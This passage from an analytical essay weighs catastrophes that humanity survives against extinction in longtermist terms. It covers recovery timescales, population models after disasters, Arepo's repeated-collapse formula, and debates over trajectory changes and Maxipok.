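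That total is longer than Rodriguez's best-guess range of 100 to 3,700 years, mainly because it excludes any help survivors would get from books, ruins or knowledge of farming. A group that kept farming would skip the first stage. China cut the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could buy machines and learn methods from countries that had already industrialized, and no such countries would exist after a worldwide collapse.

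Riris and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to study population declines over the past 30,000 years. Most societies took 100 to 500 years to recover, and the longest recovery took about 2,000. Societies that had suffered more frequent declines tended to recover faster. It is encouraging that early societies regained their populations, but this isn't direct evidence that survivors could rebuild industry.

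These averages exclude societies that never completed a stage, so they are much better evidence of how long a successful recovery would take than of how likely recovery is. A delay of 5,000 years would matter a great deal to the roughly 200 generations who lived through it, but very little to somebody who expects humanity to last for a billion years, provided that recovery eventually happened.

### Is each rebuilding harder than the last?

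Survivors who regained today's technology would also regain the ability to destroy civilization again. Arepo argues that longtermists have paid too much attention to whether survivors could recover that technology and too little to what would happen next. Arepo defines success as settling other stars, so that humanity no longer depends on one planet.

In this argument, civilizations are like people who live on apples from a very tall tree. Each civilization picks the lowest fruit, so the next has to climb higher. If rebuilding is twice as hard each time and the first civilization strips the lowest 100 metres, the second strips the tree up to 300 metres and the third up to 700.

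Arepo turns this into a formula. If the annual risk of collapse is r, a civilization that needs N years to get from dangerous weapons to safety has a (1 − r)^N chance of succeeding. Scarcer resources slow development and so increase N. The table assumes a dangerous period of 120 years that began around 1945, so about 40 years remain. For a rebuilt civilization, N is the full 120 years multiplied by a factor for any extra difficulty, so the column with no extra difficulty uses N = 120.

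| Annual risk | Our chance now | After a collapse, no extra difficulty | 1.4 times harder | 4 times harder | 16 times harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 89% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 14% | 6% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

At the lower risk, rebuilding that is 16 times harder cuts the chance of success from 96% to 15%. This loss is 84% as large as the loss from extinction, even if survivors are certain to regain today's technology. At the higher risk, a collapse removes nearly three quarters of the chance of success even if rebuilding is no harder, because the new civilization has to start the dangerous period again.

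The amount of extra difficulty is mostly guesswork, and Arepo says it is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. Poorer civilizations might build fewer nuclear weapons, so the annual risk might fall as the dangerous period got longer. The figures count only the next attempt, although survivors of a second collapse could try again with worse odds. Whatever the exact number, getting back to the technology of 2026 would not restore all of humanity's prospects if the most dangerous years still lay ahead.

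Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested that leftover materials could make rebuilding civilization at least as easy as building it was the first time. Arepo replies that this is a one-off gain, most of which disappears after a few centuries, while resource losses build up with every collapse. That seems right for repeated collapses, but for a first collapse followed by a quick recovery, the leftovers might well matter more than the lost resources.

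Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated repeated collapses in ten imagined futures over 1,000 years. Civilization was active for between 38% and 100% of its lifespan, depending on the scenario. The results depended most consistently on how fast it used up resources and what share of them was restored after a collapse.

In Blanco and colleagues' "Wild West" scenario, a civilization starts with 700 units of resources and uses 1.5 a year, so it collapses after about 467 years even without an outside shock. It lies dormant for 70 years, then restarts with 70 units, which last only 47 years. The researchers chose these values to suit each scenario instead of measuring them. The model also restores some resources after every collapse, so it can show how often civilization might fail but not whether a real one would recover.

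### How much weight should a survivable catastrophe get?

*Irrecoverable collapse* argues that preventing permanent collapse may matter more than preventing extinction. A pandemic or nuclear war that kills a large share of humanity seems much more likely than one that kills everyone, and if the survivors never recovered, the loss of future lives might be almost as great as extinction would cause.

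A simple formula shows how likely a permanent collapse would have to be. Let e be the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction, and u the chance that survivors never recover if it doesn't. Suppose also that an unrecovered collapse loses the whole long-term future and that a full recovery loses none of it. The expected loss, as a share of the loss from extinction, is

e + (1 − e)u

For example, if e = 0.1% and u = 5%, the loss is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05, or about 5.1%. A catastrophe 100 times as likely as direct extinction then carries about five times as much weight. If u is instead 0.1%, the loss is about 0.2%, and the same catastrophe carries about a fifth as much weight as extinction. The two carry equal weight when u is about 0.9%.

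The next table keeps e at 0.1% and the catastrophe 100 times as likely as extinction, both of which are illustrative figures. The values of u from Rodriguez and MacAskill are their estimates under particular assumptions, not estimates for any specific war or pandemic.

| Chance of never recovering (u) | Basis | Weight compared with direct extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Rodriguez's most optimistic odds | 0.11 |
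| 0.1% | Illustrative | 0.2 |
| 3% | Rodriguez's pessimistic timescale, lower natural risk | 3.1 |
| 5% | MacAskill, with accessible coal | 5.1 |
| 10% | MacAskill, without accessible coal | 10 |

So two people who are optimistic about recovery can disagree about priorities. In this example, someone who thinks survivors have a 99.9% chance of rebuilding should put extinction first, while someone who thinks they have a 95% chance should put the survivable catastrophe first. When MichaelA proposed modelling recovery in more detail, Michael Wiebe objected that people's assumptions would almost entirely determine the estimates. That is a fair criticism of any precise value of u, but Bostrom's ranking already assumes that u is very small.

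The likelihood and the chance of recovery must also be estimated for the same kind of disaster. A catastrophe that kills 10% of people may be 100 times as likely as extinction, but it probably has a much lower u than one that kills 99%. If the deadlier catastrophe is only ten times as likely as extinction and its u is 5%, it has about half of extinction's weight.

The formula leaves out any harm that remains after industry returns. If recovered civilizations lose a share d of the future's value on average, the loss becomes

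e + (1 − e)[u + (1 − u)d]

Arepo's model gives a d of about 8% at an annual risk of 0.1%, even with no extra difficulty, because the new civilization has to go through the dangerous period again. If e and u are both 0.1%, a catastrophe 100 times as likely as extinction then carries about eight times extinction's weight, instead of a fifth of it.

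## Whether population would return to its former level

Recovery here means that population returns to its former level. Survivors could rebuild their factories and laboratories without recovering in this sense. If half of humanity dies and the survivors have just enough children to replace themselves, industry may return within decades, but every later generation will be half the size it would have been.

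In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, an economics paper that became a chapter of the 2025 book *Essays on Longtermism*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept the ethical assumptions behind prioritizing extinction prevention, and the premise that most of the lives at stake lie in the far future. They dispute the assumption that population would recover after any disaster short of extinction. They conclude that preventing extinction may be as valuable as its advocates claim, but that other work might be equally valuable.

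### The long-term value ratio

The comparison starts with governments that care only about people alive now. U is the share of present lives that a disaster spares, and W is the share of all present and future lives that it spares. Both are 1 if no disaster happens and 0 if humanity soon dies out. Governments can spend money to make each disaster less likely, but each extra dollar reduces the risk by a little less than the one before.

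A government that spends its budget well will keep moving money towards whichever disaster offers the largest saving in present lives per dollar. It stops when the last dollar does equally well everywhere. For every disaster i,

(fall in probability per extra dollar) × (1 − U_i) = λ

where λ is the same number for all of them. Now add a donor who also counts future lives, and who has too little money to disturb this balance. The donor's extra dollar achieves

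(fall in probability per extra dollar) × (1 − W_i) = λ × (1 − W_i)/(1 − U_i)

The fraction at the end, the long-term value ratio, is the share of all present and future lives that the disaster would take, divided by the share of present lives it would take. In an extinction, all of these lives would be lost, so both shares are 100% and the ratio is 1. The donor can ignore how likely each disaster is and how cheaply anyone can prevent it, because governments have already allowed for both.

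Suppose the last million dollars spent on preventing either kind of disaster saves ten present lives on average. With eight billion people alive, that money must reduce the probability of extinction by 1.25 in a billion, or the probability of a disaster that kills 10% of people by 12.5 in a billion. If 10^16 people would otherwise live in the future, reducing extinction risk by that amount saves 12.5 million of those lives on average. Reducing the risk of the smaller disaster saves as many if it would leave every later generation 10% smaller. If population would mostly recover, so that only 0.1% of future lives were lost, it saves 125,000, one hundredth as many.

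Real governments may not spend this carefully. If they neglect extinction so badly that a dollar spent preventing it would save five times as many present lives as a dollar spent elsewhere, a lesser disaster needs a ratio above 5 to take priority. A disaster that kills more than a fifth of humanity can't reach that ratio, because no disaster can destroy more than 100% of the future.

### Three models of family size

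Whether a lesser disaster has a ratio below 1 depends on how many children the survivors have. Alexandrie and Eden first consider a disaster such as a plague, which kills people but leaves land, buildings and machines intact. If half of all workers die, each survivor has twice as much equipment to work with. If capital earns a third of all income, as the paper assumes, wages would at first rise by about a quarter. Ordinary people in Europe seem to have become better off in this way after the Black Death.

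In the social norms model, people want whatever family size their culture considers normal, and higher wages make no difference. The population stays 50% lower than it would have been, at least until the norms change. The ratio is 1 for a disaster of any size.

In the Malthusian model, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, natural resources such as farmland limit the population. After a catastrophe, each survivor has more land, so the survivors grow richer and have larger families until the population returns to its old ceiling. Recovery is guaranteed only in this model. Its ratio is below 1 and approaches 0 as the time after the recovery gets longer.

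The economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro developed the third model in the late 1980s. It has no fixed limit on resources, and parents value both their own consumption and their children. Higher wages help them afford a larger family, but also mean they lose more pay for each hour spent on a child. If the second effect is stronger, survivors have fewer children than before and the population keeps shrinking after the plague ends.

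To compare the two effects, Alexandrie and Eden put standard figures into the Barro-Becker model, including an assumption that each child takes up 16% of a parent's working time. In the model, population partly recovers from disasters that kill less than about 13% of people. After deadlier disasters, the eventual loss is proportionally larger than the initial one. The difference is greatest for a disaster that kills about 35% of people, where the eventual loss is just under 2.4 times the initial one and population settles more than 80% below its original level.

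That would be an extraordinary result, and history gives it little support. In the radiocarbon study by Riris and colleagues, most early societies returned to their former population within 500 years, much as the Malthusian model would predict. But those societies lived by foraging or simple farming. Since the Industrial Revolution, fertility has fallen as incomes have risen, the opposite of what Malthus expected. Alexandrie and Eden ask readers to conclude only that some lesser disasters *could* have a ratio above 1. Even if their figures are right, the amplification hardly matters for the worst disasters, because one that kills 99% of people can't have a ratio above 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

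### A war that destroys capital too

Wars destroy factories and cities as well as people. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the world's capital. Alexandrie and Eden assume constant returns to scale, so half the workers with half the equipment produce half as much. Each survivor then has the same wage and wealth as before, and so has no economic reason to want a larger or smaller family. The population stays 50% lower than it would have been, and the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1.

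| Model | A plague kills half of humanity | A war kills half and destroys half the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Stays at half | Stays at half |
| Malthusian | Recovers | Recovers, unless the war also ruins half the land for good |
| Barro-Becker | Falls below half | Stays at half |

In a summary of the chapter, Alexandrie says that none of the models predicts recovery after such a disaster, "at least if natural resources are destroyed in the same proportion". Few wars would destroy natural resources in that proportion. But the exception in the table is also a reason to protect farmland from permanent damage, since in the Malthusian model a permanent loss of half the land has a ratio of 1.

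The same reasoning applies to wars of other sizes, and it reverses Parfit's ranking of the two gaps. If the war that kills 99% of people also destroys 99% of the capital, and population never recovers, it prevents 99% of all future lives. Killing the survivors prevents the other 1%. The first gap is then 99 times as large as the second, even for someone who holds the total view and expects 10^16 future people. If population never recovers from lesser disasters, then in terms of numbers, extinction differs from them only in size. The minister Andrew Leigh, by contrast, said in a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website (2026) that extinction is "not simply a very large negative shock".

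The assumptions are much harder to believe for a catastrophe that kills 99% of people than for one that kills 50%. One per cent of the world's factories couldn't produce 1% of world output if their suppliers were gone, and 80 million people would have far more good land than they could farm. The loss of suppliers makes a permanent loss of population more likely, but the spare land makes recovery more likely.

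To show that somebody could buy a permanent increase in population, Alexandrie and Eden price an odd package. It combines bed nets, at about $5,000 per life saved, with enough investment to give the person saved an average share of the world's capital. Capital earns about $4,000 a year per person, so at a return of 10% that share is $40,000. The package costs $45,000, and $100 buys about 0.0022 of a life. If that adds permanently to a population of eight billion, and 10^24 lives lie ahead, the gain is

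0.0022 × 10^24 / (8 × 10^9) = 2.75 × 10^11 lives

That is more than 1,000 times what Greaves and MacAskill estimated for $100 of spending on biosecurity.

Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this literally. The sum requires the Barro-Becker model to hold indefinitely, and they call the package unconventional and perhaps politically impractical. Another problem is that 10^24 is 100 million times Bostrom's conservative estimate for life on Earth. Nearly all these people would have to live in space or as simulated minds, and their number would hardly depend on how many children families in malarial regions had in the 2020s.

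### Shrinking without a catastrophe

Population may fall even without a disaster. Geruso and Spears, whose projection of future births Thorstad used, argue in *With a Whimper* (2023) that a shrinking population should not be expected to recover on its own. Two thirds of people live in countries where fertility is too low to prevent decline. In 27 countries with reliable records, the average number of children per woman over a lifetime has fallen below 1.9 at some point since the generation born in 1950, and it has not returned to 2 in any of them.

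If fertility everywhere settled at 1.66 children per woman, annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to below 10 million by 2445. In their updated chapter, *Depopulation and Longtermism* (2025), Geruso and Spears call depopulation "a risk, not a certainty".

A return to replacement fertility, a little over two children per woman, would stop the decline but wouldn't return the population to its former level. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, modelled a world in which fertility first falls to 1.66 and later rises to replacement. Each 30-year delay in starting that rise leaves the population about 19% smaller permanently.

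Suppose 80 million people survive a catastrophe. If women have an average of 1.66 children, each generation is about a fifth smaller than the last, and fewer than 10 million people remain after ten generations. If each generation is instead 10% larger than the last, the population returns to eight billion in about 1,200 years.

Today's birth rates are a poor guide to whether population would return to its former level. Spears and colleagues attribute low fertility partly to better alternatives to having a child, such as higher education and paid work. Many of those alternatives would disappear if industry collapsed. But Geruso and Spears say that nobody really knows why fertility is falling in such different societies, so nobody can be sure it would rise again.

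A small population might also make slower technical progress. Geruso and Spears give three reasons:

- Specialists: a much smaller world would have fewer molecular biologists, and might not be able to develop something like an mRNA vaccine.
- Ideas: any number of builders can use Pythagoras's theorem without using it up, so each extra person who has ideas can benefit everybody.
- Fixed costs: deflecting an asteroid costs the same whether it threatens ten billion people or ten million. If both populations are equally rich per person, a 0.1% tax on the larger one raises twice as much as a 50% tax on the smaller one.

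Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, finds that in standard growth models, if population keeps falling, living standards stop rising while humanity gradually vanishes. The paper's working version adds that even an ideal planner can get stuck in this outcome by acting too late.

Alexandrie and Eden's war example leaves out the effect on technology. If halving the population delayed the development of protection against asteroids or plagues, the war would eliminate more than half of the expected future and its ratio would be above 1. But survivors would inherit ideas that earlier populations of their size had to discover. Geruso and Spears note that keeping knowledge usable also takes resources, which a small population might struggle to provide.

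### Would fertility behave this way for long enough?

The ratios of 1 all assume that the population never recovers. If a war halves the population for T years and humanity lasts L years in total, with an otherwise constant population, the ratio is T/L. For a loss that lasts 10,000 years, the ratio is 0.5 if humanity survives for 20,000 years and 0.00001 if it survives for a billion. Over a very long future, even an extremely slow recovery restores the priority on extinction.

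A commenter in the forum discussion of *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* thinks the population would almost inevitably recover after a catastrophe. Over hundreds of generations, genes and cultures that favour large families should spread until resources limit the population again. A group of 10,000 people that grew by 10% per generation would number eight billion in about 3,600 years.

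Geruso and Spears reply to this kind of argument that high-fertility groups are having fewer children too. High fertility once meant six children, now means about 2.5 and may soon mean 1.8. Many children also abandon their parents' way of life. This is good evidence about the next century or two, but over thousands of generations, a single group that kept having large families would be enough to change the result.

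Alexandrie replied to the commenter that such timescales matter only if humanity has a decent chance of lasting that long. If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, the chance of surviving for 100,000 years is 0.004%. But this reply is hard to reconcile with the premise, which the paper grants, that most lives lie in the far future, because at a constant 1% risk humanity can expect only 99 more centuries. If the expected future is enormous, most of it comes from the small chance that humanity lasts for millions of years, and in those futures selection has plenty of time to work. Alexandrie and Eden mention a similar objection in a footnote and say their challenge is most pressing for people who expect low fertility to last or the risk of extinction to stay high.

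Another difficulty is that governments can't always target disasters of a single size. Disease surveillance makes mild epidemics, plagues that kill a third of humanity and plagues that kill everyone less likely. The ratio for a programme like this is an average over all the disasters it helps to prevent, weighted by the present lives it saves from each. Suppose lesser plagues have a ratio of 0.1 and extinction has a ratio of 1. If 90% of the present lives saved come from preventing lesser plagues and 10% from preventing extinction, the programme's ratio is 0.19. This is only 0.09 above the ratio for preventing lesser plagues alone, while the ratio for preventing extinction alone is 0.9 above it. If lesser plagues had a ratio above 1, the mixture would shrink their advantage in the same way.

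Machines could also make the size of the future population less dependent on human births. Alexandrie and Eden suggest that AI might lead to rapid growth in machine labour until energy or land runs short. Resources would then limit population, as in the Malthusian model, and a catastrophe that humanity survives would do only temporary damage. Geruso and Spears accept that if artificial minds can have good lives, human depopulation might be "no big deal", but they doubt that anyone can be confident such minds will arrive before the supply of scientists and engineers dwindles. The type of catastrophe also matters, because a plague would leave computers and power stations standing, while survivors of a nuclear war might have to rebuild the chip industry before machines could make up for the missing people.

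## Lasting effects of mass catastrophes on values and institutions

Suppose a nuclear war kills half of humanity, and within a few centuries the survivors' descendants rebuild industry and restore the population. They might still have a more brutal government than people had before the war, or a narrower view of whose suffering counts. If those differences lasted, the war would have made the rest of history worse without causing an existential catastrophe.

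*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* describes humanity's situation at any moment as a point in a space with many dimensions, including technology, coordination and wisdom. Survivors of a catastrophe could regain their earlier level of technology and still have far less coordination and wisdom than before.

### Trajectory changes

Beckstead's thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), set out the idea of a trajectory change, which alters where the world is heading as well as how fast it gets there. Curing a child's blindness, by contrast, gives the child a better life and may help a country's economy grow slightly sooner. Similarly, if Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later. The US Constitution is an example of a trajectory change, because the men who wrote it could easily have written a different one, and it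 is now hard to change.

Beckstead counted existential catastrophes as extreme trajectory changes. Later writers often use "trajectory change" more narrowly, to mean a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs. The EA Forum's *Trajectory change* requires the change to persist at every point in the long-term future.

The idea threatens Bostrom's ranking because a 1% risk of losing the whole future lowers its expected value by 1%, and so does anything that is certain to make the whole future 1% worse. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) concludes that Bostrom's calculations support improving any feature of the far future that depends on what people do now. Preventing extinction is one way to do that, and it may or may not be the best.

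Bostrom replied by email that anyone can make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, until it amounts only to "do what is best". He thought the concept of existential risk was useful to the extent that likely futures fall into two sharply different groups, very good and very bad. He also suggested that many civilizations that start out good enough would gradually approach the best possible path.

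In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill judges an event's long-run importance by multiplying its significance (how much better or worse it makes the world at any given time), its persistence (how long that effect lasts) and its contingency (how unlikely the same effect was to happen anyway). Suppose a catastrophe brings to power a regime that makes life 20% worse for 10,000 years, and nothing like it would have arisen otherwise. About 400 generations would suffer, but if humanity lasts a billion years, the loss is only 0.0002% of the future's value, compared with 20% if the regime never ended.

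### How mass death could do lasting damage

Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, applied this reasoning to disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people. He thought such disasters were much more likely than extinction for almost every danger, except perhaps advanced AI. He also thought civilization would probably recover fully from one, but might never do so. Multiplying the probability of such a disaster by the probability that civilization never fully recovers, he guessed that these disasters threaten humanity's long-term potential about as much as extinction does.

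Beckstead's general reason was that historians don't agree on why science, democracy and toleration advanced so quickly over the last few centuries, so nobody knows what would stop them. He compared humanity to someone who looks after a sapling without understanding how saplings work, and so can't be confident that it will still become a great redwood after losing 40% of its branches.

He also described some specific ways in which a catastrophe could do lasting damage:

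- Authoritarian rule: a disaster that hit open societies hardest would leave authoritarian states with more of the world's power, and advanced technology might later make their rule permanent.
- Values: some societies reinforce toleration and equality, but others could reinforce the opposite. The more global culture becomes, the easier it is for one set of values to dominate everywhere.
- Cooperation: the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War. In a more violent world with better biology, a similar programme could end in extinction.
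- Technological mistakes: people would still have to decide how to build superintelligent AI or whether to alter the climate, but they might be less careful and have worse governments.

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, add that the survivors might not be typical of humanity. Subsistence farmers and hunter-gatherers would be among the people most likely to survive a collapse, and the scientific outlook might be lost. People might also blame industry for the disaster and refuse to rebuild it. Baum and colleagues expect a rebuilt civilization to be different from this one and probably smaller, mainly because it would have less fossil fuel. They warn against confidence on this point, though, and a different civilization would not necessarily be worse.

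The paper lists five priorities that a utilitarian who gives future welfare full weight might adopt. They include preventing extinction, preventing permanent collapse, and, if long-term effects can't be predicted, improving life in the near term. Any of the five could be right, depending on the facts, but Baum and colleagues complain that earlier writers chose among them without much empirical study of how civilizations develop.

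Some of this damage fits within Bostrom's framework. Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that raises existential risk without itself being an existential catastrophe. He took the idea from public health, where researchers count deaths from cancer and heart disease but also estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord guessed that removing the possibility of war between great powers might eliminate as much as a tenth of this century's existential risk. With a total risk of one in six, that would be more than one percentage point, over 100 times his estimate for all natural risks combined.

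So even a strict follower of Maxipok has a reason to prevent wars that would leave survivors. If a recovered civilization faced an 18% risk of existential catastrophe instead of one in six, the future's expected value would fall by 1.6%, before counting any harm from worse values or governments.

### Are nearly all futures either excellent or worthless?

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi examine Dichotomy, their name for the assumption behind Bostrom's reply to Beckstead. It holds that nearly all possible futures fall into two clusters, one close to worthless and the other very good, and that nothing people do now can produce an outcome in between. If this is true, a catastrophe that humanity survives can do serious long-term harm only by making the bad cluster more likely.

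One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilization will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. People who are rich enough run out of selfish things to buy, so they might eventually spend most of their money on doing good, even if they only weakly want to. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no limit, such as the desire to collect galaxies. Moral desires can also be mistaken, and a civilization might spend its wealth on building more and more temples to its god. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and ignore it, or avoid any argument that might change their mind.

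Dichotomy might also be true if value has a ceiling. Most of us wouldn't give up a future in which a hundred billion people live happy and free lives on an unspoiled Earth for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that such a future is already close to the ceiling. If so, many different futures might be about equally good.

But the ceiling on value would have to be low enough that most surviving civilizations would come close to it, and high enough that ours hasn't already. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that badness has a similar limit, since ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures could then differ enormously in how bad they are. With roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, even a minuscule chance of the worst future could make humanity's survival bad on average, which would not support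 Maxipok.

The third defence is that the best use of resources may be more than a thousand times as valuable as almost any other likely use, so a civilization that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. Some evidence from human experience supports this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But the perceived strength of light and sound grows much more slowly than the stimulus, and the same may be true of pleasure. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the claim, which seems right because it concerns every possible mind and the evidence comes only from human brains.

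Even if the claim is true, different groups may divide the available resources. If people who pursue the best use control 30% of space and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future has about 30% of the value it could have had. This is the paper's most persuasive argument, because nobody has to settle what is most valuable to accept it.

A reader on the forum where MacAskill and Assadi presented the paper objected that division among a vast number of groups might have the opposite effect. Good and bad groups would average out, so most futures would be about equally good and the main task would be to survive until the division. This argument holds only if the groups' values are independent. If the groups all descend from one society that a catastrophe has made more cruel, the average will be worse too.

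### A world government that prevents extinction

MacAskill and Assadi use a hypothetical case to show how Maxipok could recommend doing harm. In it, terrorists have weapons that create a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

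If the future without the government is worth 1 when humanity survives and 0 when it doesn't, the expected values are:

- Without the government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- With the government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Maxipok favours the government because it removes the risk of extinction, even though it lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04. The government would be worth having only if the original risk were above 5%.

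The paper divides the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action changes P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁, so the total change in expected value is

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the existential impact and the second is the trajectory impact. For the world government, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05.

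The same formula separates the ways a mass catastrophe could do harm. Suppose a war leaves industry intact but raises later existential risk from 10% to 15% and makes the surviving future 2% worse. The existential impact is −0.05 and the trajectory impact is 0.85 × (−0.02) = −0.017. The increase in existential risk therefore does about three times as much damage as the change in values, and only the increase in risk would count under Maxipok.

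Some readers thought the paper criticized too strong a version of Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi define it as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall is also near-best at reducing existential risk. Bostrom called it a rule of thumb, and one wrong result doesn't show that a rule of thumb is useless. One reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which *most* of the predictable ways humanity could get permanently stuck would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could have had. Those outcomes would then already count as existential catastrophes, and Maxipok would usually be good advice.

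This is a reasonable defence of using Maxipok to choose between AI research projects. It is less convincing as a reason to neglect mass death, because even a small trajectory change can matter a great deal if the disaster that causes it is much more likely than extinction.

### The weight of a small lasting loss

The formula for the expected loss from a catastrophe already has a term, d, for the share of the future's value that is lost even if survivors recover:

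e + (1 − e)(u + (1 − u)d)

Arepo's estimate of d came from having to live through the most dangerous years again. Worse values and institutions would add to it.

Suppose that the chance of extinction (e) and the chance that survivors never recover (u) are both 0.1%, and that d is 2%. The loss is

0.001 + 0.999 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2% of the loss from extinction. The next table shows how much weight a catastrophe 100 times as likely as direct extinction would carry for different values of d.

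| Average loss after recovery (d) | Weight compared with direct extinction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2% | 0.4 |
| 0.8% | 1 |
| 2% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 5.2 |

A lasting loss of 2% raises the catastrophe's weight from a fifth of extinction's to more than twice extinction's, even though survivors are almost certain to rebuild. If the catastrophe is only ten times as likely as extinction, the lasting loss has to be nearly 10% for the two to have equal weight.

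An average loss of 2% could come from a 10% chance that a plague leads to permanent institutions 20% worse than the alternative, and a 90% chance that its effects eventually disappear. It doesn't have to mean that all later societies would be exactly 2% worse. Nobody has measured the probability or the size of the lasting loss, and history is a poor guide to both.

### The Black Death and the world wars

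Beckstead lists the death tolls of the worst disasters of the last thousand years:

| Event | Deaths | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1350 | 75–200 million | 17–45% |
| First World War | 15–65 million | 1–4% |
| 1918 influenza | 50–100 million | 3–5% |
| Second World War | 40–85 million | 2–4% |

He concludes that these events mostly don't seem to have endangered the progress of civilization, but he points out that this is weak evidence about a future catastrophe. The Black Death came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it had less to disrupt. The other three each killed about 5% of the world's population or less, and a different outcome to the Second World War might have seriously damaged social progress.

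The Black Death may have changed institutions for centuries, but differently across Europe. In much of western Europe, the shortage of workers helped peasants escape serfdom, while landlords further east eventually tied peasants more tightly to the land. Historians disagree about how much the plague contributed to either result. If it contributed to both, its effect depended largely on who already held power.

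Physical damage from a catastrophe seems to fade more quickly than its political effects. The economists Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland found that by 2002, 27 years after the Vietnam War, American bombing had no robust effect on local poverty, literacy or population density. The First World War helped bring the Bolsheviks to power, and the state they founded lasted until 1991. The Second World War left eastern Europe under communist rule for four decades, but it also discredited Nazism and led to the creation of the United Nations.

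Some institutions last much longer than that. Genetic evidence from India indicates that many neighbouring caste groups have hardly intermarried for thousands of years. This shows that an unequal social order can survive many changes of government, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe created that order. Even 3,000 years is only 0.0003% of a billion years, so none of these examples comes close to showing that a change in values could last for most of humanity's future.

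### Would the effects wash out?

In March 2025, the forum debated whether a little extra money or effort is better spent reducing the chance of extinction or improving the futures in which we survive. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, hosted by Tremlett (2025), Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, whereas a change in values or institutions could easily disappear with time. He asked whether the case for improving the future depends on some event soon making those values permanent.

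MacAskill answered that such "lock-in" is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, although he said he hadn't thought about it much. Neither offered a calculation, so each answer is at most an informed guess.

*Beyond Existential Risk* explains how lock-in could happen. An advanced AI system enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and reload the original to check that its goals hadn't changed. Groups that settled other star systems might also hold them indefinitely, because attacking across such distances would be difficult. One forum commenter doubted that even an AI's values would stay fixed, since new evidence could change how it understood the concepts in its instructions.

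The effects of a catastrophe would only have to last until one of these events. In the paper's example, a dictator starts with enough power to rule for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and during those twenty obtains AI that can keep the regime in place permanently. MacAskill compared this process to billiards, with one temporary change affecting the next until something becomes permanent. A nuclear war that weakened the democracies shortly before such AI arrived could therefore shape the far future, even though earlier wars had no comparable effect.

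However, a war that destroyed the chip industry would also delay the AI, perhaps by centuries, and the war's political effects would have to last that long to make any difference. Moderate catastrophes, which shift power between countries but let technology keep advancing, may be the most likely to have permanent effects in this way. A collapse that killed 99% of people would probably change society much more, but survivors' descendants would have much longer to undo the change before anything made it permanent.

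MacAskill and Assadi don't work through a case in which a mass catastrophe has lasting effects on values or institutions. Their main examples of lock-in are the goals of the first advanced AI systems, the legal rights of digital minds, the first world government and the division of space. They also include whether today's most powerful countries remain democratic, which is the clearest link between their argument and a war or plague. Anyone using the paper to defend spending on pandemic preparedness still has to show that a pandemic would affect one of these things.

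### Could a catastrophe make the future better?

A disaster could also have good lasting effects. Beckstead had heard people suggest that it could serve as a warning and make governments prepare for worse disasters. It might also delay dangerous technology more than it delayed moral progress, leaving people wiser when the technology arrived. He replied that warnings tend to be narrow. For example, people cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for protection against disease, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. He judged that the harmful effects would outweigh the helpful ones, but admitted that this would be hard to justify formally.

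His judgement depends partly on his view that the present is unusually good by historical standards. If scientific institutions and relations between powerful countries are better than normal, a violent disruption is more likely to worsen them than improve them. That seems plausible, but not everyone shares his view of the present. In *Discussion Thread*, where people explained their votes in the 2025 debate, several doubted that the future is good on its current path, citing the treatment of farmed animals and the possibility that we will treat digital minds the same way.

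Others thought people overestimate how well they can predict any long-term effect except extinction. One voter was uncomfortable about shaping the future at all, because visions that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today. In the symposium, Tyler John described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, while admitting this view was cynical and oversimplified.

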